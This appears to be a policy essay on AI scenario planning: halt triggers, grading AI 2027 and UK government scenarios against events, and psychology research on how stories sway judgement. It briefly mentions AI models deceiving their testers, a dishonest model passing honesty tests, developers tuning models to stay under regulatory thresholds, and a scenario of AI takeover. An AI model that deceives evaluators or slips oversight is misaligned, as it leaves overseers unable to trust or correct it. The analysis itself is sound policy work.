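The objection is strongest for decisions that nobody can undo. Once a company has released an open-weight model, no government can recall every copy. Other policies have long lead times. If a system for verifying an international halt takes three years to build and governments get one year's warning of a take-off, they have to start building it two years before the warning. If they wait for better evidence, they have in effect chosen to go without a halt.

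But governments can't pursue every policy at once. For the AI Stall scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption. For Precarious Precipice, they recommend international limits on how far societies automate, if needed. A government could prepare for both but would struggle to carry out both. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes, which is more convincing for emergency plans than for a moratorium that might delay new medicines.

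It often helps to divide a policy into a slow part and a fast part. Training inspectors, drafting a treaty and designing devices to monitor data centres take years, while ordering a halt could take days. In the invented table, suppose that doing the slow part in advance raises light regulation's score in take-off from 0 to 5, the same as the halt's. With a 10 percent chance of take-off, this adds 0.5 to the expected value, so the preparation is worth doing if its drawbacks lower the score by less than half a point in every scenario.

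### Triggers

For the fast part, governments need to agree in advance on a trigger, meaning a signal and the action that follows it. New Zealand's DPMC advises officials to use stress tests to work out which events should change a policy, how to monitor for them and what the change should be. Participants in Ottawa similarly asked for objective milestones with a planned response to each. The Asterisk statement describes ongoing work on metrics that would show early which of its two futures is arriving.

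A trigger has to be set early enough to leave time to act. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous once it can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, and a government needs a year to respond. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it will double three times during that year, so the trigger has to be at 160 / 2³ = 20 hours. If it doubles every two months, the trigger has to be at 160 / 2⁶ = 2.5 hours. By February 2026, the best models could already handle tasks of about 12 hours, which is past the 2.5-hour trigger.

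Setting the trigger early leads to more false alarms. In the invented table, a false alarm that turns light regulation into a halt lowers the score by 5 points in slow progress and 2 in continued progress, or 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 points on average. An alarm that always sounded in time for a take-off would add 0.5. The government would therefore do better without the alarm if the chance of a false alarm were above about 14 percent. If an unregulated take-off scored −20 instead of 0, the alarm would add 2.5 points, and the government could accept a chance of a false alarm of up to 69 percent.

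Companies also have reasons to hide the signal. The clearest early sign of a take-off might be research speeding up sharply inside one developer, which outsiders couldn't see unless the company had to report it. A developer that knew the threshold could train its models to score just below it. Governments might also ignore an alarm, since a halt that seemed reasonable when it was planned would seem very expensive when it was due. They could make an alarm harder to ignore by writing the halt into law, so that it started automatically and a minister who wanted to cancel it had to explain why in public.

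## How accurate have AI scenarios been, and do they improve judgement?

A trigger works only if officials can tell which scenario is unfolding, so they have to compare the scenarios with events. By late 2026, enough time has passed to do this for *AI 2027* and both UK sets. Psychologists and management researchers have also tested whether scenarios improve people's judgement about the future, though mostly on topics other than AI.

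### How to grade a story

A grader first searches the scenario for dated, measurable claims, such as "the best model scores 85 percent on a certain coding test by mid-2025". A claim like "AI agents become more useful" doesn't qualify because it has no date and nothing to measure. The grader then looks up what happened and scores the difference.

The AI Futures Project compares the speed of real events with a scenario's timeline using a multiplier it calls the pace of progress. If an event takes 20 months from publication instead of the scenario's ten, the pace is 0.5. Dividing the scenario's remaining timings by the pace gives new dates for the rest of the story. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about month 21 to month 32, or all of 2027. At a pace of 0.65, the climb would run from month 32 to month 49, or December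 2027 to May 2029.

Much of a story can't be graded this way. *AI 2027* describes models that developers "frequently" update, and one reader of the project's grading complained that nobody had defined the word. The reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining, while the graders accepted more frequent model releases as enough. Other claims are too easy to get right. The AI Futures Project admits that its passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published.

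Exploratory scenarios need a different test, which is whether events stay within the range that the whole set covers. The five UK scenarios differ on purpose, so most of them could turn out wrong without anyone having made a mistake.

### The grades for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. Both had helped write *AI 2027*, so they were grading their own predictions.

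| Item | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace, depending on the curve |
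| Speed-up of AI software research | Rises during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story began |
| Computing power | Grows quickly | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that models would gain 13 points on the coding test, but they gained 2.5. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

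The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but grouping them into categories and averaging those gives 58 to 66 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories, and their reason seems fair. They are less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be.

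A bigger problem with forecasters grading themselves is that some of the "results" are their own estimates. Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed open-source programmers down. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The graders had to choose an estimate between figures like these.

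They also now think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they believed at the time, and this accounts for most of the poor score on that item. The speedup would fall short of the prediction from this lower starting point even if it grew at the predicted rate.

Coding tasks have two marks because the project's original graph contained an error. Progress was about on pace with the curve that the project's model should have produced, but well behind the published curve.

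### From a third too slow to five months ahead

In July 2026 the pair added a note that the pace now looked more like 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of this rise came from new data, but they had also changed which predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for the coding test, which had done very badly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. The 65 and 75 percent figures are therefore not quite comparable.

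The chapter of *AI 2027* on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but the next one did not. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives heavy priority to acquiring computing power. The researchers think they would probably have heard about this by now, though they are not China experts. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which had not risen at all on their chosen survey measure. They also doubt that the leading companies are as secure as the fictional OpenBrain. They did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, which they had put at about six months and one analysis measured at four.

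In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, a closely related measure, the speed-up of AI software research, had still been well behind the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

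Their forecasts have also shifted back and forth. During 2025 they moved their dates later. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. In November the whole team forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

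Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their views too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings don't bear on the later step that sceptics mostly doubt, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything. They doubt it because data on other kinds of work may be much harder to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments.

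The estimate is also imprecise. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, with the same 80 percent share, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The "five months ahead" grade covers one important item, and it is much less certain than a revenue figure.

### Other graders and other forecasters

Outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker*, published a year after the scenario, follows 53 predictions and counts 27, or just over half, as confirmed (14), ahead of schedule (3) or on track (10).

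The tracker also found that dangers were arriving before the abilities expected to produce them. Predictions about benchmarks and computing power were mostly running late, but some about security came true early. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-2 reaches this stage in early 2027.

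A pace of 65 or 75 percent looks better when *AI 2027* is compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. *AI 2027* also expected too much progress, whereas most forecasts expected too little.

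Its authors had company on some items, though. People who took a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88 percent on the same coding test by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81. They were too pessimistic about money, and predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. (The survey wasn't a neutral sample of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that it helps to track something like the *AI 2027* view of the world.)

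Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, when language models couldn't keep up a conversation. It described the following five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog, says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is a sympathetic judge, and his overall impression is much weaker evidence than a list of graded claims. Kokotajlo has since conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

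There is also a selection effect. People still talk about the 2021 story because its predictions came out well. If a hundred people had written such stories, a few would have looked accurate by luck, and nobody would quote the others. Kokotajlo's second attempt is better evidence of skill than the first, because readers knew about it before the results came in.

### Why a good start says little about the ending

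Because the two endings of *AI 2027* fork only in the autumn of 2027, a correct prediction about 2026 supports both of them equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the bad "race" ending a 70 percent chance and the "slowdown" ending 30 percent. The reader also thinks that, under either ending, there is a 60 percent chance that AI will write most code at the leading companies by mid-2026. If it does, the race ending has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the slowdown ending 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is still a ratio of 70 to 30. The reader now has good reason to trust the scenario's timeline more, but no new reason to expect the race ending.

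To shift those odds, the reader needs evidence that is more likely under one ending than the other, such as evidence about whether training produces honest AI systems or whether governments are willing to slow down. Evidence about honesty is hard to get. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objects that people grade capabilities rigorously but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. This is a little too strong, since researchers do catch models deceiving them in tests. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a dishonest model that is good at tests could also pass.

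The pace of progress matters indirectly. If the dangerous systems arrive in 2027 instead of 2029, governments have two years less to reach an agreement, and the slowdown ending becomes less likely. The odds of each ending also depend on how governments behave under pressure, and *AI 2027* has so far predicted politics less accurately than software. Several of its clearest misses are political, including that China has not merged its AI projects and that the public has paid less attention than the scenario predicted.

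A forecast can also be right about most of its parts and wrong overall. Another commenter on the grading cites a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated when AI would transform the world. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when they actually improved by about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year is less than a fourfold improvement (1.3⁵), while 200 percent is a 243-fold improvement (3⁵). Someone who graded the three inputs equally would have given the report two out of three and missed why its dates were wrong.

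### How the UK scenarios aged

The UK's first set had a short life, since its replacement came only 14 months after publication.

When the Government Office for Science reviewed its five critical uncertainties, it decided that they still covered the main questions. It kept all of them except the separate axis for jobs, with minor changes. For instance, it moved shortages of chips and data from the ownership axis to the capability axis, where they have a more direct effect. But it completely rewrote the evidence and all the narratives.

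The 2023 scenarios needed updating because so much had happened. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes with a 50% success rate. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, which means it had doubled roughly every three months. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained far more cheaply than its Western competitors had trained theirs, and the US government shifted its emphasis from safety to growth. At the low end of the 2023 capability axis, AI in 2030 would still only respond when prompted, as a chatbot does, but by 2026 companies were already selling agents that planned and carried out long tasks with little supervision.

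The team tried to make the new edition's scenarios last by focusing on broad outcomes in 2030, such as where people would still have an advantage over AI, rather than following individual models. One part still went out of date within four months.

In the June 2026 edition, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both use the lowest capability level, at which AI systems in 2030 help with scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model mostly received one prompt per problem.

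On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximation. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, published by GeekRadar, describes papers dated 4 December in which another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong that month, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

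One could defend the Slow Burn scenario by pointing out that its AI already beats experts in "verifiable" fields such as software, where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics is such a field. The proofs also don't show that AI meets the other half of the definition, since a model can prove theorems without being able to learn continuously once people are using it. Nor do they show that AI can negotiate a contract or run a hospital department.

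That makes much of Slow Burn defensible, including its slow adoption and modest job losses, but not the sentence about breakthroughs. On that point, the scenario's AI in 2030 is weaker than the real AI of October 2026. How much this error matters depends on the policy. A ministry that tests its research funding against Slow Burn is using assumptions that are already out of date, but the error hardly matters for a scheme to retrain accountants. The simplest fix would be to split the capability axis into work that a computer can check and work that needs human judgement, and to raise the minimum level for the first.

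### Why a detailed story seems likely

All this concerns whether the stories are right. A separate worry is what they do to the people who read them.

In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

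*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) also reports a July 1982 test of 115 people at a congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

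The analysts judged the more detailed event over three times as likely as the simpler one, presumably because the invasion gave them a reason for the break. Critics of the Linda problem have argued that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. That interpretation can't explain the congress result, because each group saw only one of the two events.

Scenarios of AI work in the same way. The claim "AI causes human extinction by 2035" gives no reasons, while a story in which a company automates its research, misses the signs of deception and hands over control does. A reader may think extinction more likely after reading the story, although it is only one of many routes to that outcome. This gives some experimental support to Krier's complaint that a scenario's flow makes its assumptions look more coherent than they are. The complaint applies equally to hopeful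 scenarios, including *Plan A*.

Simply imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Shortly before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, though they had learned nothing new about the voters. Carroll (1978) explained the result by availability, our habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

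Carroll, like Tversky and Kahneman, measured how likely people thought an event was. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) also looked at what people did. In one of their experiments, some householders heard about the advantages of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. Some weeks later, about 20 percent of the first group had subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second. Choosing a television service is very different from choosing an AI policy, but the result suggests that stories can affect what people do as well as how they answer questionnaires.

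There are partial remedies. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks among men in a survey, 65 percent of people committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only 25 percent did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The organiser of a scenario workshop could ask, "Out of 100 ways the next decade might go, in how many does AI take control?" They could also collect the answers before handing out the story.

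### Does it help to read several scenarios?

Scenario planners reply that the bias can be useful. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, argues that people are usually overconfident about the future they already expect. A vivid story makes a neglected future seem more probable than it should, and this can counter the overconfidence by spreading people's beliefs over more possible futures. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios.

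This finding is about confidence. Wider ranges are an improvement if the old ones were too narrow, as they often are, but they are not necessarily more accurate. An official who expected superhuman AI researchers between 2035 and 2040, and now expects them between 2033 and 2045, is less certain but could still be wrong.

In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning has a different benefit, reducing the framing effect. People often choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, Lifland's estimate for Plan A can be stated as a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover or a 28 percent chance of suffering one, and some readers would probably support the plan in the first version and oppose it in the second. In an experiment with management students, a full scenario-planning exercise reduced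 this effect. It also improved decision quality by the study's measure, but Meissner and Wulf assessed the decisions at the time and did not track how they turned out over the following years.

The most realistic of these studies is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), in which Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues worked with experts who were judging long-range investments in freight transport infrastructure. Unlike Schoemaker, they found no consistent effect on confidence. After considering a scenario, though, the experts thought better of a project that would be useful in it and worse of one that wouldn't. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

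In this experiment, scenarios affected choices without making people generally more or less sure of themselves. The experts may have differed from Schoemaker's students because they knew the subject well. The result also fits Carroll's, in that a single scenario shifts people's judgement towards whatever would help in that scenario. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* will probably favour controls on the leading companies, and one who reads only Augmented Growth will probably favour retraining schemes. Giving both ministers both scenarios seems an easy precaution. None of these experiments could test whether the flexible policies they might then prefer are better.

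### Experiments with stories about AI

A few researchers have tried similar methods on AI itself. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos had the language model GPT-4 write pairs of short scenarios. In the first of each pair, generative AI harms people through the media, for example by replacing journalists or spreading false stories. The second adds to the same world the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which require telling people about certain uses of AI, including deepfakes.

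They then asked 234 people to rate the scenarios for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the harm to vulnerable groups. Comparing the ratings within each pair showed that readers thought the law had helped with harms to labour and wellbeing, but had done little about harms to social cohesion and security.

This method is quick and cheap, and a ministry could use it on a dozen drafts of a law. But the readers were rating GPT-4's account of what the law would do. If the model tends to write stories in which labels work, the law will look effective even if people would ignore the labels. It would help to have people who know the industry mark the sentence where each story stops being believable, as in scenario scrutiny. Barnett and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to brainstorm about policies, and it seems well suited to that.

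*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on public opinion with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about the immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern throughout.

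That counts against one version of AlgorithmWatch's objection, that stories of extinction crowd other problems out of people's minds. It doesn't settle whether they crowd those problems out of a parliament's limited timetable. Results for headlines, which take a few seconds to read, also may not apply to *AI 2027*, which takes a good part of an afternoon and has characters, dates and a plot. Its two endings make it unusually well suited to an experiment. Readers could get the same story up to the autumn of 2027 and then be randomly assigned either the race or the slowdown. Researchers could ask them for the odds of a takeover and their choice of policy before reading, straight afterwards and a month later, to find out whether the ending had changed their minds and for how long.
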